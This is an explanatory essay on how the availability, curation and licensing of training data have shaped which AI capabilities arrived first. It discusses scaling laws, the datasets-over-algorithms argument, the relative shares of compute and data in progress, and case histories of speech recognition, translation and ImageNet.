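# How data availability and licensing shape which AI capabilities arrive first

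## What makes data usable for training AI?

Training data are the examples an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and a chatbot learns from trillions of words. Fields differ enormously in how many examples they have, how carefully people have labelled them, and who may copy them. AI capabilities, meaning the kinds of task a system can do to a stated standard, have also arrived at different times. Machines could transcribe speech and name the objects in photographs years before they could write working programs or compose a passable song, and they proved hard theorems later still. The question is how far differences in data explain that order.

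### How a model learns

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted as it learns. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model through a broad collection of material. With text, the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the words so far. A token is a word or part of one, and developers measure text in tokens. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct answers. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI merely harness what this one simple process produces. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months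 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. However, a stronger model had written those examples. Copying from a stronger model spreads a capability with little data but cannot create one that no model yet has.

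Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked examples. The model attempts a problem, and the developer's software rewards it if the result is good. People sometimes judge the results, but in mathematics and programming an automatic test can often do so by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running the program. The developer needs a supply of problems and a way to score attempts, and the attempts become the training material. A field with few recorded solutions is therefore more suitable for training if attempts are easy to test.

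Researchers judge when a model has learned something by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. The well-known MMLU benchmark consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. A strong model in 2022 answered 67.5% of them correctly, and by 2025 the leading models scored above 90%. These scores are convenient for dating progress, but they can mislead because the training data may have included the questions, and because high scores often overstate how useful a system is at work.

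### Four conditions

Data must meet four conditions before developers can train a model on it: someone has recorded it, the developers can get access to it, they may lawfully use it or at least expect that nobody will stop them, and someone has put it into a form the model can learn from.

A great deal of what people know can't be used for training because nobody has written it down or filmed it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Most training data comes from Western sources, and things every Ethiopian knows are poorly documented online. Some of this knowledge is presumably in Amharic books that no developer has ever had in digital form, so the low score may partly reflect a lack of access rather than a lack of records.

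Scanned library books are a clearer example of data that exists but is hard for researchers to reach. Google and HathiTrust, a digital library shared by universities, hold scans of very large numbers of books. US courts have accepted both projects as fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of copyrighted works without permission, but outside researchers can't simply get the scans to train on. In *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, Desai and Riedl (2024) call it inefficient to make every researcher buy the books and scan them again. They propose a secure repository where researchers could train models without the books leaving it, and the books' authors would get a share of the fees.

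By contrast, pirated book collections, or "shadow libraries", are easy to obtain but hard to use lawfully. Desai and Riedl accept that there is a strong case for training on copyrighted text as fair use, but they deny that a fair purpose excuses every way of getting a copy. In their view, a developer who assumes it may train on hundreds of thousands of illegally copied books is on "precarious grounds". Companies still built products on such libraries, and lawsuits followed. The condition has to include developers' expectations because a judgment that comes after training can cost a company a great deal of money but doesn't change when the model first worked.

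Several kinds of law can restrict the use of data for training. Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their works, and training involves copying. Contract binds those who accept a website's terms of service, and the *New York Times*'s terms forbid the use of its articles to train software. Trade secrecy protects information that a business keeps confidential, such as the records of a production line. Privacy law restricts the use of information about identifiable people, even when it is on a public page. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, a summary of a 2025 report on the automated copying of websites, also lists database rights and a person's rights over their own likeness, among others, and warns that the rules differ from country to country. Many sites also post a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors should not collect. When Desai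 and Riedl wrote, it was unsettled whether ignoring that file had legal consequences. They think it should have none if the use is fair and the page is not behind a paywall.

Data must also be prepared for training, which is the condition outsiders most easily overlook. A hospital might own a million X-ray images and have every permission it needs, but keep the diagnoses in handwritten notes filed under a different numbering system. A model could learn from the images what X-rays look like, but not which of them show pneumonia until somebody had matched the notes to the images. Even with ordinary web text, developers have to remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and convert the rest to a standard format. Some fields have a curation tradition, meaning settled habits of collecting, labelling, depositing and sharing data, and their members have done much of this work for their own purposes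 long before AI developers use the data.

### How too little data limits a model

Once data meets all four conditions, there is still the matter of how much of it there is. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results:

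L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.0 means that the right token typically got a probability of about 14%. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

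The constants first published were inaccurate because the fitting software had stopped too early and the results had been rounded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

For a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the data penalty is 2085.43 divided by 1 trillion to the power 0.3658 (about 24,500), which gives 0.085. For 100 billion tokens, the divisor is about 10,560 and the penalty is 0.197. The difference of 0.112 means that the model trained on less data gives the right token a probability about 11% lower on average.

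However large N becomes, the loss on 100 billion tokens stays above 1.817 + 0.197, or 2.014. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974. So on this fit, no model trained on a single pass through 100 billion tokens would match Chinchilla, whatever its size. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, which used the same computing power on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, and Chinchilla beat it across a large range of tasks.

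Developers had been training their models on too little text. Earlier guidance was to meet a tenfold increase in computing power with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three, because α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with computing power raised to the exponent (α − β)/(α + β). With the corrected constants, that exponent is about −0.03, so the ratio barely changes. A developer with a hundred times the computing power therefore needs about ten times the text, and eventually has to work out where to get it. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but with diminishing returns, which the modified version of the law in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*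 (2025) takes into account.

The exact data penalties are less reliable than the trend. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of B, and 1 trillion tokens is outside the range of the original experiments. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored five outlier runs they had excluded, the constants changed, lowering the two data penalties to about 0.05 and 0.13. With or without those runs, ten times as much data still cuts the penalty by a factor of two to three.

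The law predicts average loss, not success at any given task, and this matters more for the order in which capabilities arrive. D counts tokens regardless of subject, so a billion tokens of celebrity gossip and a billion of organic chemistry count the same. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a predictable linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some abilities level off as models grow, and a few get worse. However, according to research reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss does correspond to capability across changes in scale and design, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. If the link holds only for a fixed dataset, then the dataset's contents matter as well as its size.

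The law also doesn't cover what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives them capability scores of 127 and 149 and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. The blogger TheZvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Pretraining progress has since picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

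### Three dates for one capability

"When could AI do this?" is ambiguous because it can refer to three dates. The demonstration date is when somebody first shows the capability, the competence date is when a system reaches a stated human standard, and the release date is when the public can use it. These dates can be far apart. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. That gives a competence date for olympiad problems, but OpenAI had not released the model.

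The distinction between demonstrating a capability and releasing it matters most when the law is suspected of causing a delay. In February 2026, clips from Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, spread widely on social media. Disney, Netflix, Sony and other studios were among those that sent legal demands, according to Axios (2026) in *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. ByteDance paused the global launch in March, according to people familiar with the matter cited by TechNode (2026), and Caixin Global (2026) reported that the company had restricted the use of realistic faces and protected characters. Copyright delayed the release but not the demonstration, since the studios were reacting to the clips. Dating the capability by its worldwide launch would therefore suggest that the law delayed what AI could do,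 when it only delayed who could use it. The law can postpone a demonstration only by keeping data out of the training run, which is much harder to observe.

### The competing explanations

Three explanations for the order in which AI capabilities arrive are based on data. The simplest is that AI first masters whatever people have recorded most of. If so, fields with many usable examples should not lag behind fields with few. The second is that a field's tradition of curating data matters more, so a modest collection that is well labelled and open to all can be more useful than a huge, messy one. The third is that legal protection determines the order. In that case, capabilities that depend on closely guarded material should arrive late, and later in countries with strict laws than in countries with permissive ones.

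Causes other than data may also explain why a capability arrives when it does. It may arrive when a large enough training run becomes affordable, or when algorithms improve. The transformer, the design behind most current models, brought significant improvements in translation, image recognition and speech recognition. The datasets for these tasks have little in common, which suggests that data doesn't explain everything. However, algorithms and data are not always easy to separate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the scaling rule of Hoffmann and colleagues was equivalent to multiplying computing power by between 1.75 and 4, depending on the size of the model. That advance was the discovery that models needed more text. Automatic checking may matter too, since a model can practise without limit wherever a machine can mark its answers. So may demand,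 because companies build what they expect to sell, and their budgets may do a good deal to determine which capabilities arrive first.

Demand is also the hardest of these factors for a historian to assess, because it leads companies to create data. A company that expects to sell transcription will pay people to transcribe, so a large dataset will appear shortly before the capability whether or not a lack of data was holding it back. The informative cases are those in which one factor changed while the others stayed the same, such as when researchers applied an old algorithm to a new dataset.

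## Have breakthroughs followed datasets more closely than algorithms?

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay for Edge, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross listed six famous advances that each seem to have combined an old algorithm with a new dataset. Writing soon after the last of them, he calculated how old the algorithm and the dataset were at the time of each advance.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
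|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Recordings of newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats chess champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
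| Google's GoogLeNet nears human skill at naming objects, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| DeepMind's program equals people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that datasets were the limiting factor, and that the algorithms for future breakthroughs may already be published but unused because nobody has built the right datasets. He thought machines might pass standardised exams within a few years using existing algorithms and hardware, given suitable training material. AI models now pass such exams, but this doesn't confirm his explanation, because they use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and far more computing power than anyone used in 2015.

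### Problems with the six cases

The size of the gap depends heavily on how Wissner-Gross dated the algorithms and datasets. He dates each algorithm by its original version, even though he describes five of the six systems as using a "variant" of it. But he sometimes dates a dataset by its latest edition. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because they were last updated in 2010, though two of their sources, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, began in 2001 and 1971. If he had dated both Watson's algorithm and its documents by their origins, or both by their latest versions, most of the gap in that case would disappear.

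The speech case is doubtful for another reason. Wissner-Gross calls the 1994 result human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but the dataset he names consisted of newspaper articles and other texts read aloud, and read speech is much easier to transcribe than conversation.

Two of the datasets are hardly training data. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who helped build Deep Blue, list its database of grandmaster games as one of five reasons for its success, alongside custom chess chips, massively parallel computing, deeper search of promising lines and a complex formula for evaluating positions. Deep Blue used a summary of grandmasters' choices to give some moves a bonus, mainly in the opening, and then relied on search. It didn't learn to play from the games. The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of games with automatic scoring. It contains no examples of good play, and DeepMind's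 program produced its own training data by playing the games. Without these two cases, the averages are 18 years and 2 years, so the pattern holds, but it rests on only four cases, three of which concern language.

Wissner-Gross also picked his cases with hindsight. Testing whether new datasets bring breakthroughs would require counting the datasets that no breakthrough followed, and nobody seems to have kept a list. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the nearest substitute. Of 3,765 benchmarks for language and image processing, only 51% had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10% of language datasets featured in as many papers as the other 90%. An unpopular dataset isn't necessarily a failure, since a better one may have replaced it, but publishing a dataset doesn't guarantee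 that anything will follow. Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 records of benchmark scores by shape. In 241 of them, scores stayed nearly flat for some time and then jumped. The benchmark already existed, so something else must have caused the jump, such as a new method, more computing power or a different training set.

Researchers may build datasets for problems they think are nearly solvable, just as companies create data for products they expect to sell. This would also produce a short delay between dataset and breakthrough. Google collected its 1.8 trillion tokens in the same year as its translation result. Collecting them looks like one step in the project, and Google could presumably have done it earlier if the rest had been ready.

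### Two later cases

Two advances since 2015 fit the pattern badly. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples, used the three-year-old transformer. Web text data was much older, as Google had released word-sequence counts from a trillion-word collection of web pages in 2006, 14 years before GPT-3. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins with near-experimental accuracy, also in 2020, relied on attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Biologists had by then been depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank for at least 40 years.

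With these two cases added, the average age of the algorithms falls from 18.2 years to 14.4, and the average age of the datasets rises from 2.7 to 8.8. The medians move much less, from 18.5 to 15.5 for algorithms and from 2.5 to 3.5 for datasets, because only two of the eight cases are new. In both new cases, large collections existed for many years before anyone had the methods and hardware to exploit them. A defender of Wissner-Gross could also date both datasets by their latest edition, which would make them almost new but hide that delay.

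### More data for the same algorithm

Experiments can separate the effects of data and algorithms better than comparing dates can. Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft, and before designing a cleverer algorithm, they tried giving existing ones more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001). The task was choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". As in pretraining, the correct answers came from the text itself. Banko and Brill trained four simple learning algorithms on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

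Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words. The algorithms also became more alike. When one made a mistake, another got the answer right 26% of the time at a million words, but 16% of the time at a billion. Letting the algorithms vote improved accuracy when data was scarce but slightly reduced it when data was plentiful. Banko and Brill concluded that the field should put more effort into collecting data and less into comparing algorithms. Hundreds of billions of words were already online, but researchers kept using collections of a million words or less, partly because these had become the standard for comparing results.

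They also tested whether classifiers could label their own training data. Starting from a million correctly labelled words, they added text that ten versions of a classifier had labelled the same way. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.9% as they added more. A billion words of correct text gave 98.8%, so real data was hard to replace, at least with these methods. However, the experiment shows an existing ability improving rather than a new one arriving, and processing a thousand times more text also takes more computing power.

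Eight years later, Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned the idea into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Speech recognition and translation, they noted, had succeeded before seemingly easier tasks, such as sorting documents by subject. They argued that people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, such as television captions or European Union documents, and that this work produces a huge supply of inputs matched with correct outputs. People don't routinely parse sentences on that scale, so linguists had to annotate them by hand. This argument uses data availability to explain why some capabilities arrived before others, whereas Wissner-Gross's table compares only the delays within each case.

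The article is mostly argument, but it cites a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with pieces of other photographs. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm worked well with millions. Mihai, in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, reports a similar comparison from a lecture by Efros. Google researchers had used a neural network to work out where photographs were taken and had beaten Efros's simpler method, which looked for the most similar photograph with a known location. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked them to try his method on their larger dataset, and it did about as well as the network.

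Halevy and colleagues acknowledged that algorithms mattered too. They wrote that Google's trillion-word collection could provide a complete model of some tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". Researchers in 2009 evidently didn't know how to do this well enough to build anything like GPT-3.

### "Only new datasets"

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a 2025 essay by Jack Morris, is the boldest recent version of the claim that breakthroughs follow datasets. Morris matches four breakthroughs with four sources of data. Image recognition took off in 2012 when a neural network called AlexNet learned from ImageNet. From 2017, transformers made it possible to learn from the text of the web. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from people's judgements of which answers were better in 2022, and its reasoning model o1 learned in 2024 from verifiers, tools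 such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Morris argues that the basic learning methods all existed by the 1990s, and that without the transformer, researchers might have got similar results from an older design.

The fourth case uses the word "dataset" very loosely, since compilers provide a way to test answers. They have existed for decades, but became useful for training only once language models could produce correct answers often enough for training to reward them. Even in the other cases, Morris says that new methods "unlocked" the data, which gives the methods considerable credit. His suggestion about older designs has been tested, and the results contradict it.

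In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading design before transformers, on the same kind of web text. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computing power used in 2023, they estimate that switching to transformers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. An LSTM might eventually have learned what GPT-3 did, but needing so much more computing power would probably have delayed it by years.

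### The case for computing power

Wissner-Gross's table leaves out hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines how performance rose with computing power in five fields. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs and 49% among Go programs. In both games, ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of about 240 Elo points, roughly half the gap between a chess master and a grandmaster. Computing power accounted for 87% of the variation in protein folding performance, but only five of around 200 papers gave enough information to use.

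These percentages probably overstate the effect of computing power. Algorithms and data improved over the same decades, and a regression with computing power as its only explanatory variable attributes their effects to it as well. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results. Those experiments show that computing power matters, but not that it accounts for 88%. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, three years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. This suggests that a better algorithm would have produced the breakthrough earlier without any new game data or chips.

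Faster chips also become available to every field at about the same time, so they can explain why one capability came before another only if the later one needs more computing. Chess and Go fit this explanation. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that the system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used about 7,500 times as much computing power as the chess system Deep Blue.

### Dividing progress among its causes

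To measure these contributions directly, researchers usually estimate how much less computing power a newer model needs to match an older one. By one much-cited estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient in this sense between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters usually call this gain "algorithmic progress", although it includes the effect of better training data. Anson Ho, who helped produce that estimate, now considers the name misleading in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a model from late 2024 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2 from 2019, and Ho doubts that changes in design could account for that.

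Gundlach and colleagues looked for the algorithms responsible and found that most of the innovations they tested gave less than a twofold gain each. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain they could reconstruct came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the discovery that models should train on more text for their size. Both changes give larger gains as computing power grows, so some of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may come from more spending on computing. The result depends on extrapolating from tiny models to training runs about 100,000 times larger. The team didn't test datasets, and relied on a rough estimate from other studies that better data gave up to a threefold gain.

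Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. He observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits Qwen3's training data, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the tasks that benchmarks measure. To see where the gains come from, he proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same computing power.

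In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model design and a public text collection for each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing power would, and better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent of each other.

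This is more compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings than it seems. The 2019 starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest algorithmic gain Gundlach and colleagues found. They also measured prediction loss, while Patel and Han measured success at answering questions, which depends more on having suitable text. Patel and Han caution that small models benefit unusually from careful data selection, and that newer designs are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible.

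Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or about 15,600-fold over six years. Computing power would then account for 72% of pretraining progress from 2019 to 2025, data for 18% and model design for 10%, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. These shares are only indicative, because they assume that gains from small models also apply to the largest ones and they leave out reinforcement learning.

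The twelvefold gain from data also had little to do with quantity. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models in the experiment would have needed only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had 9 billion. Most of the newer collections were drawn from the same archive of web pages, so the improvement came from extracting and choosing text better. Which text is better depends on the task. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the benchmarks were mostly general multiple-choice questions in English. Patel and Han expect that programming tests would have given very different results.

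## How did shared datasets steer speech, translation and image recognition?

Patel and Han's small models improved mainly because someone had chosen their training text well. Whole fields have organised themselves to curate data in this way. Speech researchers began in the 1980s, and researchers in translation and image recognition followed. Their curation could make a capability arrive earlier even if the field had no more raw data than others.

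### The common task method

In 1966 a US government committee led by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reported that machine translations were harder to understand than human ones and cost more once people had corrected them. Three years later Pierce criticized speech recognition just as harshly. According to *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), by the statistician David Donoho, Pierce thought researchers were too impressed by theories of language and not interested enough in whether their systems worked. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) says that US research on machine translation virtually ended for over a decade. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also stopped funding speech recognition for ten years from the mid-1970s.

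When DARPA returned to speech in about 1986, it used a procedure that would show whether a system worked. Donoho, following the linguist Mark Liberman, calls it the common task framework. It has four steps:

1. The organisers publish a training set in which every example comes with the correct answer, such as recordings with their transcripts.
2. Several teams use it to build competing systems for the same task.
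3. A neutral referee runs each system on a test set that the teams have never seen, and gives it a single score. For speech this is usually the word error rate: the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words actually spoken.
4. The teams meet to explain what they changed and how much it helped. The organisers adjust the task if necessary, and another round begins.

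Because the teams had to explain their methods, everyone could start each round with the best ideas from the previous one. In a 2011 AAAS talk, Liberman said that the procedure began as a guard against fraud, but that its most important effects may have been to make it easier for newcomers to join and to speed up communication. According to Donoho, Liberman also observed that error rates fell by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, until they neared a limit that depended on the task and the quality of the data.

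The procedure needed a lot of shared data, which even the largest companies struggled to afford in the early 1990s. Creators of existing collections often kept them to themselves or shared them on inconsistent terms. DARPA therefore invited bids to run a central supplier. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC Overview* recounts that Liberman wrote the University of Pennsylvania's winning bid and that the consortium opened in 1992. Its members pay an annual fee and keep every dataset it releases that year. At first it only distributed data, but in 1995 it began recording telephone conversations because DARPA's programmes needed them. By 2022 its catalogue had over 900 datasets in 107 languages and dialects. The engineering history website ETHW's profile *Mark Yoffe Liberman* says that the consortium has supplied more than 3,600 organisations in over 70 countries.

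Other groups worked with the data DARPA had commissioned, so its choices influenced research it didn't pay for. The newspaper recordings in Wissner-Gross's table came from a DARPA speech programme, so the three years between that dataset and the 1994 result partly reflect DARPA's timetable.

Donoho argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task method systematically. His later paper, *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), attributes AI's recent progress to shared data, shared code and contests, and predicts that any field adopting them will speed up. The history of speech recognition fits this claim, but DARPA resumed its funding when the method was introduced, so we can't tell from that history how much of the progress came from the method. Contests also need tasks that a referee can score quickly, and such tasks may be easier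 for machines to learn anyway. Protein science would be a better test because it has different funders and a different kind of data, and its researchers have held a similar contest, CASP, since 1994.

### Parliaments and translation

Statistical translation systems learned from parallel text, which is the same text in two languages. If "maison" often appears in French sentences whose English versions contain "house", a program can infer that one word probably translates the other. This requires many translated sentences, and few organisations translate as much as a bilingual parliament. A team at IBM obtained a digital copy of the Canadian Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, which Canada had already paid to have translated between English and French. The team made enough progress with it that DARPA extended the common task method to translation in the late 1980s.

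*Europarl* (Koehn, 2005) describes a similar project using the proceedings of the European Parliament. Koehn wanted to translate between German and English, but the Parliament published its debates in all 11 official languages of the European Union. Koehn downloaded about 80,000 files per language and matched up the sentences, mainly by length, which produced around 30 million words in most languages. Koehn then trained a system for each of the 110 combinations of source and target language, which took about three weeks on a cluster of 16 machines. The Parliament's website let anyone reproduce the text if they named the source, so copyright was not an obstacle. Koehn warned that getting permission for other collections often took a longer legal process.

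Parallel text determined whether a pair of languages could have a translation system, but not how good the system would be. Koehn scored the systems with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. All 110 systems learned from roughly a million sentences, yet Spanish to French scored 40.2 and Dutch to Finnish only 10.3. Finnish uses word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words. Its vocabulary in the collection was about five times as large as English's, so a system saw each word form less often. BLEU may exaggerate the gap, because it counts a Finnish word with one wrong ending as entirely wrong.

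Funders also influenced which languages researchers worked on. Koehn noted that most groups worked on translating Arabic and Chinese into English because US agencies were involved, and Google's 2005 advance was in those same languages. Researchers had largely neglected the problems of translating into languages with complicated word endings. In 2007 the organisers of the *Shared Task*, a translation contest, used Europarl partly to test how well existing methods worked for languages other than English.

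A later edition of the collection, *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011*, covers 21 languages. They include Estonian, which has only about a million speakers but became an official EU language when Estonia joined in 2004. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers but no comparable parliamentary record.

For many smaller languages, the main translated text is the Bible. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that covers 1,600 of the world's 7,000 languages. It reports that the system raised the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well from about 200 to over 400, or roughly 6% of the total. The system can produce translations of at least some value into about 1,200 languages. Models can often understand a language with little training data by drawing on what they learned from other languages, but they can't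 write it reliably. Because the available collections lean towards religious and formal writing, the team also had people create new training text in 108 languages with extremely little data. A translation system can now be built for a language that has no parliamentary record, but for most languages the system is still poor.

### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

Parliaments produced translated text in the course of their work, but nobody was labelling millions of photographs for some other purpose. To build a dataset for image recognition, the ImageNet team at Stanford University had to organise the labelling. The team took a list of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and searched the web for photographs of each thing. It then paid casual workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to check whether each photograph showed the right thing, and combined several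 workers' votes. According to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners*, in Communications of the ACM, ImageNet had more than three million labelled images at its launch in 2009 and soon had almost 15 million.

From 2010 the ImageNet team ran an annual contest that gave entrants the same set of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and scored their systems on a hidden test set. A system made an error if none of its five guesses for a photograph was right. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, built at the University of Toronto, achieved 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. In 2014 GoogLeNet achieved 6.7%.

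ImageNet had been available for three years before AlexNet, and older methods had made only modest progress with it. Accuracy jumped when the Toronto team trained a large neural network on graphics chips, so the dataset was not enough by itself. But the contest made the result hard to dispute, because the winners had not chosen the test themselves, and other researchers quickly switched to neural networks.

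ImageNet's creators collected photographs without getting a licence for each one, many of them from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr, where users generally keep the copyright in what they upload. The project stated on its website that it did not own the images, and offered them to researchers for non-commercial use. Even at one dollar per photograph, licences would have cost almost 15 million dollars, not counting the work of finding the photographers. The Linguistic Data Consortium had relied on contracts and Koehn on the Parliament's permission, but ImageNet depended on copyright holders not enforcing their rights. Olga Russakovsky, a member of the ImageNet team, told Communications of the ACM that withdrawing such a widely used dataset would have been nearly impossible.

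### How popular datasets direct research

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily AI researchers rely on a few datasets. From Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used, they took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality:

G = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use)

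The Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. If they use five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, the average difference between two datasets is 24 uses and the average dataset is used 20 times. The coefficient is the average difference divided by twice the average use, which is 24/40, or 0.60. The median coefficient across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

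From 2015 to 2020 the coefficient rose by 0.113, after adjusting for each task's size and age, although the trend was weaker in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of the 43,140 uses for which Koch and colleagues could identify an institution. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, yet 57.8% of papers borrowed a dataset from another task. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their systems on data made for image generation.

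Popular datasets tend to become more popular because reviewers expect a new method to beat earlier ones on a familiar test, and an obscure dataset offers few earlier scores to beat. Researchers therefore focus on the abilities that familiar tests measure and give less attention to others, even if suitable data exists for them.

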